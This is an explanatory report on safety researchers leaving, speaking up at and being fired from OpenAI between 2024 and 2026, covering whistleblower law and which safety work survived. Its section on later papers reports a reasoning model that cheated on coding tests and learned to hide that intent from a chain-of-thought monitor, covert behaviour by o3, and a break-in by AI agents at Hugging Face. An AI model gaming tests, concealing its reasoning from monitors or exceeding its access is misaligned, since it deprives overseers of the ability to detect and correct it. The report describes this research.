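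At the second company, a bank in the Midwest, the researchers also asked 234 employees at 45 branches whether they had revised a résumé, been to an interview or talked to coworkers about getting a new job. People whose coworkers had done more of this were more likely to quit over the following two years. Once the analysis included coworkers' job hunting, coworkers' embeddedness no longer significantly predicted resignations, which suggests that it had affected them mainly through job hunting.

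| | Hospitality firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the analysis | 8,663 | 234 |
| Period after the survey | 18 months | 2 years |
| Share who quit in that period | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Average chance of quitting per year | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| Same, if coworkers are one standard deviation more embedded | 8.5% | 4.2% |

Felps and colleagues calculated the last row of the table. Their figure for the hospitality firm looks too large, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. If their standardised coefficient has its usual meaning, more embedded coworkers would lower the yearly chance of quitting there to about 13%.

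The study has another weakness common in this field. Coworkers share a manager, a workload and local job opportunities, so several of them may leave for the same reason without influencing one another. The researchers controlled for some of these factors but not for the quality of leadership, and they didn't record what anyone saw or heard a colleague do. Still, Porter and Rigby (2021) reviewed 42 papers on the subject in *The turnover contagion process* and concluded that employees do tend to imitate their coworkers' steps towards leaving, though they thought the field had no clear account of how this happens.

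A colleague's departure can lead someone to quit without changing their view of the company. They may learn that a rival is hiring, find the office lonelier, or have nobody left to do a certain kind of work with. Campbell's reasons for leaving OpenAI, for instance, don't imply that she had revised her estimate of the danger. No study in this literature seems to have measured whether people who stay adopt the beliefs of those who leave.

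If departures do work as warnings, selective attrition can hide the effect. Suppose the resignations alarm each of the 16 stayers in the invented team, and each raises their estimate by five points. Their average rises from 12.8% to 17.8%, which is still below the team's original 21.7%. If the one person now at 45% and three of the six now at 25% then leave too, the average of the remaining 12 falls to 13.8%. All 12 are more worried than at the start, but the team's average is about eight points lower. Contagion makes this more likely, since the people who take a warning most seriously are the most likely to leave because of it.

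### Keeping quiet

Employee silence means withholding a concern out of fear or because raising it seems useless. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can characterise whole organisations as well as timid individuals. Managers often dislike bad news and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They therefore centralise decisions and respond badly to criticism. Employees tell each other what happened to people who spoke up, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both.

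Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as negative or as troublemakers. The sample is too small for the exact figure to mean much, but people evidently keep quiet at work for fairly ordinary reasons, even without a threat to their equity.

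Departures could make the remaining staff less willing to object, for two reasons. If colleagues objected for months, got nowhere and left, those who remain may conclude that objecting is useless. Each departure also leaves fewer people to share the risk of objecting, as with Asch's subjects who lost their ally. In both cases, the remaining staff may be as worried as before, or more so.

Silence can also change beliefs indirectly. Someone who hears no objections may wrongly conclude that nobody has any, and keep quiet too. A team in which most people have doubts can then look unanimous to each of its members. New employees are especially likely to be misled, because they never heard the earlier arguments. After a year or two, some people who at first agreed only out of caution may have come to agree sincerely.

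### Telling the explanations apart

Almost all of these explanations could account for a fall in the number of complaints or in the average worry that staff express. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to follow the same individuals over time, collect both anonymous and signed answers, and know who had worked closely with whom.

| Explanation | What one should see |
|---|---|
| Selective attrition | The average falls, but each stayer gives the same answer as before, and the leavers' earlier answers were more worried |
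| Social influence | Stayers move towards the views of the people they now work with, and those who change teams move most |
| Justifying the choice to stay | Stayers who lost close friends come to think better of OpenAI, with less change in their view of other AI companies |
| Departure as a warning | Stayers become more worried, especially after senior colleagues leave and explain why, and more of them look for other jobs |
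| Silence | Anonymous answers stay the same while signed or public statements become milder |

Several of these effects could occur at once and might cancel out. A researcher could be alarmed by Leike's resignation in May, find reasons to stay over the summer, and by autumn be on a team where nobody discusses the matter. Surveys in April and December might show no change in their views.

Small numbers would make a change in views harder to measure. In a team of 16, one person whose answer moves from 20% to 40% raises the average by 1.25 percentage points. Felps and colleagues studied thousands of employees at the hospitality firm, while OpenAI had perhaps a few dozen people working on long-term risk. Even in an anonymous survey, it might be easy to tell who gave which answer.

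Findings about restaurants, banks and student volunteers may not apply to a research laboratory. AI researchers argue about risk as part of their work and have often thought about it for years, so a colleague's resignation may tell them little they didn't already know. They can also keep talking to the person who left. Asch's subject had no contact with his ally after the ally left to see the dean, but a safety researcher at OpenAI could have dinner with a former teammate who now works at Anthropic and read other leavers' opinions on X. On the other hand, the risk from AI is much harder to judge than the length of a line, and people rely more on one another when they can't check the answer themselves.

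The hardest problem is that the evidence about AI was changing too. Between 2024 and 2026, models became far more capable, and researchers learned more about how models misbehave and how to train them. Someone who stayed at OpenAI and became less worried might have been influenced by colleagues or equity, or might have had good reasons based on new results. Comparing stayers with similar researchers at other companies, who saw most of the same results but didn't lose half of their team, would help to separate these explanations.

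## Did speaking up work, before or after people quit?

OpenAI staff who still worried about catastrophic risk in the summer of 2024 could look at what had happened to colleagues who objected. There was a good case for staying and objecting too if those colleagues had changed the company, but it made more sense to keep quiet or leave if they had achieved nothing or lost their jobs.

### A memo to the board

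Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team from the start. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its key algorithms or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He described the aftermath to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024.

He showed the memo to a few colleagues and senior managers, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident at the company, he sent it to a couple of board members, who apparently pressed management about security. Within days he learned that management was very unhappy with him, and he got a formal warning from HR. He said someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

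The following spring, a company lawyer asked him about his views on AGI, whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the November crisis. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and he said he had been pressured to sign. The company then searched his digital records and found that he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers months earlier. It fired him and told staff that he had leaked information.

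Aschenbrenner said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster from the document before sharing it, and that OpenAI's researchers often asked outsiders for feedback on safety ideas. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that this was public, which is nearly right. OpenAI had announced that Superalignment would try to solve its problem by mid-2027, but a research deadline is not quite a forecast of when AGI will arrive. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document. By his account, the company told him that he would have received only a warning if he had not already had one over the security memo.

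OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In July, a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the employee's concerns had not led to his dismissal. She said OpenAI had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined. He had said the incident happened weeks after he wrote the memo, so they may have been talking about different incidents.

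Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether it would have fired him for that alone. His version seems more likely, because an old document with the most sensitive detail removed is a weak reason to fire someone the company had promoted a few months earlier. But he is the only source for most of the story, and he admitted that he had not always raised security concerns diplomatically.

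He was probably right about the security problem. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders told the Senate that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen OpenAI's best models, including GPT-4.

The memo got the board's attention, which is more than most internal objections achieved. In June 2024 OpenAI added Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board, though there is no evidence that the memo influenced the appointment. Aschenbrenner's colleagues could see that he had gone to the board and then lost his job. Saunders and Kokotajlo later wrote that OpenAI had fired him partly for raising security concerns, so at least two former colleagues believed his account.

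### Polite agreement

More often, managers agreed with an objection, or at least accepted it, and carried on as before. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend less effort on making models more capable. Altman claimed to agree, but little changed, according to an extract that Zvi reprinted. Leike argued with the leadership about priorities for months while his team kept asking for computing power. Saunders told the Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after "struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

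These accounts probably make internal objections look less effective than they were. People who got what they asked for had less reason to resign or talk to a journalist. If a manager delayed a launch because of a private warning, the public would probably never hear about it.

The exit agreements allow a fairer comparison, because staff made the same complaint both privately and publicly. Kokotajlo objected privately in April, but OpenAI kept the policy. After Vox published the story in May, OpenAI dropped the terms within six days. Private objections may have helped, but publicity made the company move faster.

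### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that employees like them were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable while governments had so little oversight of those companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

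They asked AI companies to make four promises:

- The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

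| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

None of the four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter gave their names. Neel Nanda, the only current DeepMind employee to sign, gave his, but said he had no specific complaint about any employer and wanted to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. The four OpenAI employees were about 0.5% of the 770 people who had worked there the previous November. Others may have agreed but thought it too risky to sign even anonymously.

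The last demand caused the most argument. Josh Achiam, a safety researcher who stayed at OpenAI, thought it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal secrets whenever they judged it right, which he called "obviously crazy". He wanted some protection for whistleblowers, but thought the signatories could have asked only to be free to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

The demand was narrower than Achiam implied. The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it first. But they did not say who would decide whether the process was adequate. If each employee decides, much of Achiam's objection still applies. Zvi, who strongly sympathised with the signatories, also thought the demand went too far as written.

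As an example of the problem, Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, wrote that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was thorough, but that a team with too little time to apply it properly might have nobody to complain to except the company that had set the deadline.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for offering few details. In The New York Times that day, Kokotajlo's only specific charge was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but later acknowledged that it had tested the model in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Platformer recognised that the signatories' confidentiality agreements made it hard for them to give more evidence of this kind.

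OpenAI responded by citing an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Both predated the letter. The company had announced the hotline in March, and Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, had reported on the committee, which Altman was to lead, a week before the letter. OpenAI had also met much of the first demand in May by dropping the ban on criticism and withdrawing a clause that threatened the vested equity of anyone it fired for breaching confidentiality. The letter may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish its internal policy on raising concerns that October. No leading AI company appears to have accepted the last demand.

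The letter probably had more effect on politicians. Two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited the Times story about the group when they wrote to Altman that summer.

### Testimony in Washington, a letter to Sacramento

Saunders declined to explain his resignation in February 2024. In September, he told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that he resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". This fits the prediction that former employees would criticise OpenAI more once it stopped threatening their equity. But by September he also had allies who had spoken publicly and an invitation from the Senate, so the equity terms may not explain the change.

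He told the senators that AGI might be only three years away. OpenAI's newest model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and he warned that without rigorous testing a developer might miss such an ability. He said OpenAI had pioneered some of these tests but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He asked for legal protection and a clear point of contact for whistleblowers, outside testing before and after release, and an independent oversight organisation.

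*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists Saunders as one of four witnesses. Another was Helen Toner, who had voted to remove Altman. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had already proposed an oversight body before the hearing, so Saunders was supporting their plan more than changing their minds. Two years later, Congress had still not created one.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans, and it would have protected employees who reported serious dangers to the state's attorney general. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would harm innovation and that Congress should set the rules. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) asked the legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom to pass it.

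They pointed out that OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to most of what the bill required, in commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The bill would mainly add a requirement to show the public that the company was keeping those commitments. They also called the threat of developers leaving California contrived, since the bill applied to anyone who did business in the state, even if they moved away. Altman had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI law, and OpenAI had not left Europe. The company said they had misrepresented its position.

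The legislature passed the bill within days, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone was using them for something risky. Their letter added insiders' voices to a campaign already well under way, and there is no sign that it changed the result.

### The fight over nonprofit control

Former employees had more success in 2025, when OpenAI was planning to free its business from the nonprofit's control. On 11 April, twelve of them asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Todor Markov wrote in his own declaration that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff while it pursued growth. Much of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot if Musk won.

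The judge refused to accept the brief, saying it contained factual claims and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide. By then, some former employees had tried a more promising route. In *Not for Private Gain* (2025), they joined legal scholars, AI researchers and nonprofit groups in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Both oversee charities and could have gone to court to block the restructuring.

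On 5 May, less than two weeks after the group published its letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said the company had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. OpenAI (2025) gave California's attorney general much the same explanation later that month, and neither statement mentioned former employees.

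The former employees probably contributed, though OpenAI might have given way without them. The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit, because they had the power to stop the plan, and Musk and several nonprofit groups had also been campaigning against it for months. But the former employees asked the attorneys general for something specific, and OpenAI conceded the main point soon afterwards. They could also describe from experience how OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people, which outside critics could not.

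The concession was also smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI still turned the business into a public benefit corporation. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, later told the court that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2025 deal without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion.

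### Under oath

Musk's case went to trial in 2026. Rosie Campbell testified on 7 May, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she described a company moving from research towards commercial products. She said she had worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed her on the need for huge amounts of computing power, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

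Current staff testified for the other side. Miller (2026) reported in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that Achiam, by then OpenAI's "chief futurist", was one of several witnesses who disputed Musk's claims. Achiam said Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company meeting when he questioned Musk's commitment to AI safety.

The jury took less than two hours to conclude unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026), and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury therefore did not have to decide who was right about safety, and Campbell's testimony had no effect on the outcome. But testifying put her account on the record, where lawyers could challenge it, which makes it better evidence than an anonymous newspaper quotation.

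### What the law now protects

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

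Senator Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with Hawley among its co-sponsors. It went to committee and does not appear to have become law.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in May 2025, not law |
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors |
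| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| Who they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, and people inside the company with power to investigate |
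| Telling journalists or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

SB 53 partly meets the second demand in the Right to Warn letter. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the company's response. But the law doesn't cover most of a company's staff, and would probably exclude an engineer on a product team who found a dangerous flaw.

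The federal bill fits Aschenbrenner's case much better than SB 53 does, because it expressly covers weaknesses that could let a foreign power steal AI technology. Under SB 53, he would have had to argue that his alignment research made him a covered employee and that weak security created a specific danger of catastrophe. If he had succeeded, and had shown that the memo contributed to his firing, OpenAI would have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

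Former OpenAI staff can take some credit for both the federal and the California efforts to protect AI whistleblowers. Grassley wrote to Altman about OpenAI's contracts in August 2024, after whistleblowers complained to the SEC, and introduced his bill nine months later. But he had worked on whistleblower protection for decades, and he cited a complaint he had made about gag clauses in 2014. In California, SB 1047 already included protections for whistleblowers before Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in support of it. The former employees gave lawmakers a vivid example of why staff at AI companies needed protection, but Grassley and the California bill's sponsor were already inclined to act.

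### Should they have stayed?

Kokotajlo had been thinking about leaving before the November crisis. "In retrospect, I should have just done it," he told Goldman. He did not regret joining OpenAI, where he thought he had learned useful things and "probably made a positive difference". He told his former colleagues that he hoped they would keep pushing for transparency from inside the company.

Brundage's wish for independence did not depend on OpenAI being unusually careless. Independence is a stronger reason to leave for policy researchers, whose work depends on outsiders trusting them. Alignment researchers who need to experiment on the largest models have more to lose by leaving, unless another company offers the same access.

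In his reply to the Right to Warn letter, Achiam argued for staying at the company, or at least for keeping its trust. He wrote that people at AI companies who worried about catastrophe had always been free to say so in public, with their leaders' support, and that there was "just one red line: don't break trust!" If safety staff threatened to publicise confidential matters, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would lose the chance to influence decisions before the company made them.

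Amanda Askell, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, disagreed with part of this. She said colleagues at Anthropic asked for her ethical concerns about launches, even though she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience supports Achiam's view that insiders can influence a launch, but it also suggests that a good company will listen to people who might slow it down. Aschenbrenner's account is harder for Achiam to answer. Taking a concern to OpenAI's own board doesn't reveal anything to outsiders, so if his account is accurate, there was more than one red line.

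None of the people who left can show that they chose correctly, because nobody knows what would have happened at OpenAI if they had stayed. If Leike had remained, the company might have kept the Superalignment team together, or it might have closed the team anyway, since by its own account the change was already under way. In the second case, Leike would have achieved little by staying, and Anthropic would not have gained a leader of its alignment research.

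Kokotajlo's regret is just as hard to check. If he had left in the middle of 2023, he would have had less vested equity to refuse, and his story of risking most of his family's wealth to keep his right to speak might have attracted less attention. He would also have known less about the company, but he could have started warning people sooner. He gained a large audience after he left. In 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI could escape human control, and Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read it. Aschenbrenner also reached far more people after OpenAI fired him. His essay on the future of AI went viral two months later (Fortune, 2025). Neither could easily have published the same thing as an employee, but their large audiences don't show that OpenAI became safer.

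Achiam, by contrast, kept his access. OpenAI put him in charge of the Mission Alignment team, which it later disbanded. There is no public example of him stopping or delaying a launch. But if he did persuade a product team to fix something dangerous, he would have had to keep quiet about it to preserve the trust he was defending.

The safety staff never tried a joint threat to leave of their own, like the one 747 employees had used to bring Altman back. About 30 people had much less leverage, and OpenAI's leaders might have been glad to see some of them go. But a resignation letter from most of the Superalignment team would have embarrassed a company that had so publicly promised the team computing power. A joint threat in early 2024, while Leike was still there to lead it, would probably have given them a better chance of getting that computing power than any of them had alone.

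## What safety work and freedom to dissent remained at OpenAI?

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on AGI and its consequences: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. It continued alignment research throughout, partly with people from Superalignment, and kept hiring researchers who worried about catastrophe. It is harder to tell how freely these people could disagree with the company. Much of the evidence comes from a dispute over three firings in October 2026.

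### Where the Superalignment researchers went

When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, it put Schulman in charge of alignment research, and he left for Anthropic less than three months later. The company does not appear to have said where the other members went, but some can be traced through research papers. Twelve people wrote the team's best-known paper, which described experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one and came out in December 2023. By the end of August 2024, five of the twelve had quit and OpenAI had fired two more. Of the remaining five, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar were still publishing alignment research at OpenAI in late 2025.

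Seven departures out of twelve is slightly more than Kokotajlo's estimate of about half. But researchers who wrote a prominent paper can find new jobs more easily than most people, so the share of the whole team that left may have been lower.

Two papers from June 2024 mostly reported work the old team had already done. In one, researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT, and reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid humans 63% of the time. In the other, Gao and colleagues broke GPT-4's internal activity down into 16 million patterns, some of which matched recognisable concepts. Leike co-wrote both papers but left OpenAI before either came out.

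Later papers are better evidence of what safety work survived. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In March 2025, Baker, Gao and colleagues had a second model monitor these steps while a reasoning model worked on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making a test pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. The researchers then penalised the reasoning model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. It kept cheating but learned to hide the intention. The researchers advised developers not to train a model's reasoning to look good, because doing so would remove the best way to monitor what the model was doing.

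In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on bad advice in a single area, such as health or car maintenance, and the models behaved badly in unrelated areas too. They found a pattern of internal activity that largely controlled this behaviour, and they could reverse the damage with a few hundred good examples. The Superalignment team had planned to do much the same with deliberately misaligned models.

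Joglekar helped develop deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI published the method in December 2024. It began as everyday safety work, mostly to stop models from helping with harmful requests. In September 2025, OpenAI and the independent evaluator Apollo Research used it to train models not to act secretly against their users' or developers' wishes. In their tests, the model o3's rate of covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model was also more likely to notice that it was being tested, which probably explains some of the improvement.

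So OpenAI continued several parts of Superalignment's research plan. It does not appear to have given anyone else the team's deadline of mid-2027 or its claim to a fifth of the company's 2023 computing power. The papers also can't show how high a priority the work was, because OpenAI grew enormously after 2023 and could have published as much alignment research as before while spending a much smaller share of its resources on it.

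### Who could stop a launch

The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced eleven days after Leike explained his resignation, was at first a weak check on management because Altman sat on it. The committee's first review, a 90-day study of the company's safeguards, recommended an independent committee. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who had just joined the board, became chair. The committee could now delay a launch until the company dealt with its concerns.

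The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring. The conditions required the committee to remain part of the nonprofit and let it halt a model's release even if the company's own rules permitted the release. Formally, this gives it more power over individual launches than the Superalignment team had. But its members are part-time directors who need the staff to tell them when something is wrong.

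Preparedness, the team that tests models for dangerous abilities, remained, but its leadership changed several times. OpenAI removed Madry as the team's head in July 2024. Altman said Madry was moving to an important research project, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over as part of unifying the company's safety work. Weng left OpenAI that November. By April 2025, Quiñonero Candela had stepped down to do technical work on healthcare, and OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, now governed preparedness work. The company advertised for a new head of Preparedness in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

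The team continued its work through these changes under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI rewrote in April 2025. The new version no longer tracked the risk that models might be used to manipulate people's opinions. It also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them, as long as OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Adler had warned about this kind of pressure from competitors in January 2025.

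Safety tests could still stop a major product. OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model at the start of October 2026 after it failed the company's own tests, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The delay was probably short, since the research group Epoch AI published its tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It is unclear whether the committee, the safety staff or the executives made the decision to shelve the launch. But that decision is better evidence than published papers that safety work affected decisions.

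### Mission Alignment and the merger with research

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Achiam, on 25 September 2024, the day Murati, McGrew and another research executive said they were leaving. Platformer reported that the team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone. A month later, when OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team, Mission Alignment took on some of Brundage's projects.

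OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. It called this a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company and said the members would do similar work on other teams. That is plausible for a team of seven, but hard for outsiders to check. They can use papers and test results to see whether a technical team's work continues, but Mission Alignment mostly reminded colleagues what the company was for, and outsiders wouldn't know if its former members stopped doing that.

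Achiam, who had argued in 2024 for staying at the company, became its chief futurist and left in July 2026 after about five months in the job.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in a reorganisation that month. He had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and succeeded Weng in 2024, and his work covered alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, according to a Wired report cited in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Glaese took the new position of vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

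The case for such a merger is much the same as the one OpenAI made for dissolving Superalignment, that safety researchers can do more if they work closely with the people who build the models. They may learn about a problem early, when it is still easy to fix. Glaese was also a credible choice, since she and Jain had both worked on deliberative alignment with Heidecke.

The drawback of the merger is that one executive now oversees both research and safety, so a head of safety who wants to slow a project has to persuade a boss who is also responsible for research. Under separate leaders, the disagreement would be more likely to reach the chief executive or the board. The merger therefore probably harmed the research less than it harmed the safety staff's ability to win arguments about it.

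### Three firings

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor models by reading their chains of thought. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

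OpenAI said at first that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. A week later the three published a reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In it they gave their own account of what they had done.

| Who | What the dispute concerned | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
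| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | METR was part of his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Wang | A sensitive email to an executive, which she opened | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened the email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | Material he shared outside OpenAI for work on joint commitments by AI companies | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior people supported the work |

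They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about a less monitorable design for new models, and said the leak had damaged their own attempt to get several companies to limit such designs. Another rumour concerned a memo to the board, but they said OpenAI had never asked them about it.

OpenAI replied the next morning that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). But it did not say publicly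 what any of the fired researchers had done.

The two sides disagree more about the rules than about the basic events. Wang accepts that she opened the email, and Balesni accepts that he shared material with outsiders. They say they had permission or made an honest mistake, while OpenAI says the policies were clear. The accounts of Korbak's case are the hardest to reconcile. He said OpenAI's head of safety told him in person that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but OpenAI did not connect the firings with METR when it spoke to Fortune.

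OpenAI could have good reasons for saying so little. Employers usually avoid publishing personnel files, and a detailed account of a leak might reveal the information the company wanted to protect. OpenAI may also know about violations that the three researchers left out. But it could easily disprove some of their claims if they were false. The IT department should have a record of Wang's request, and Balesni's managers know whether he consulted them. Without that evidence, the researchers' specific account is somewhat more persuasive than OpenAI's general one, but it does not establish that the company wanted to punish them for their views.

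Achiam, who had left by then, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but he wrote that the kind of information involved was crucial in judging whether such a damaging step was justified, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. In 2024 he had told safety staff that the one thing they must not do was break trust. OpenAI now said it had fired three of them for a breach of trust, but he still thought it owed people a better explanation.

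The case resembles Aschenbrenner's, which was also about material that a safety researcher had sent to outside experts. The two disputes suggest that safety staff run a particular risk, because they often need help from people outside the company and most engineers do not. They do not prove a policy of removing critics. California's SB 53 would not have helped much, since it does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR.

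### How open was the company before?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". In a post on X, Wang warned staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. These claims about other people's fears come from three people with a grievance, and no current employee has publicly confirmed them. Forlini described continuing argument inside OpenAI about the firings, so staff were evidently still willing to discuss them with one another.

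The fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it. A vague explanation may therefore discourage more conversations than a precise one, including some that the company would have allowed.

Korbak and colleagues wrote in the letter that before the firings, and until the previous week, they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company had encouraged them to consult independent organisations. They called this part of what made OpenAI special. Hundreds of employees had also recently signed a petition about slowing AI development, apparently without losing their jobs over it.

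This counts against the idea that the 2024 departures left behind a frightened staff who kept quiet for two years. The three had little reason to flatter a company that had just fired them, but praising the old culture helped their argument by making the firings look like a sudden break with OpenAI's standards. They were also recent hires. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025 after an internship in 2019, and Korbak and Balesni joined after starting work on a joint paper that came out in July 2025. They could describe the company in 2025 and 2026, but they were not there when Kokotajlo complained of a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks.

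Both accounts may be right. OpenAI could have become more open after the scandal over its exit agreements, when it had a reputation to repair and many researchers to recruit. The careers of the three people it fired suggest that it wanted serious critics on its staff. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute.

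### Robinson's resignation

Two days after the news of the firings, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had led transparency work on the safety team. He had also helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). No evidence links the firings to his decision to quit.

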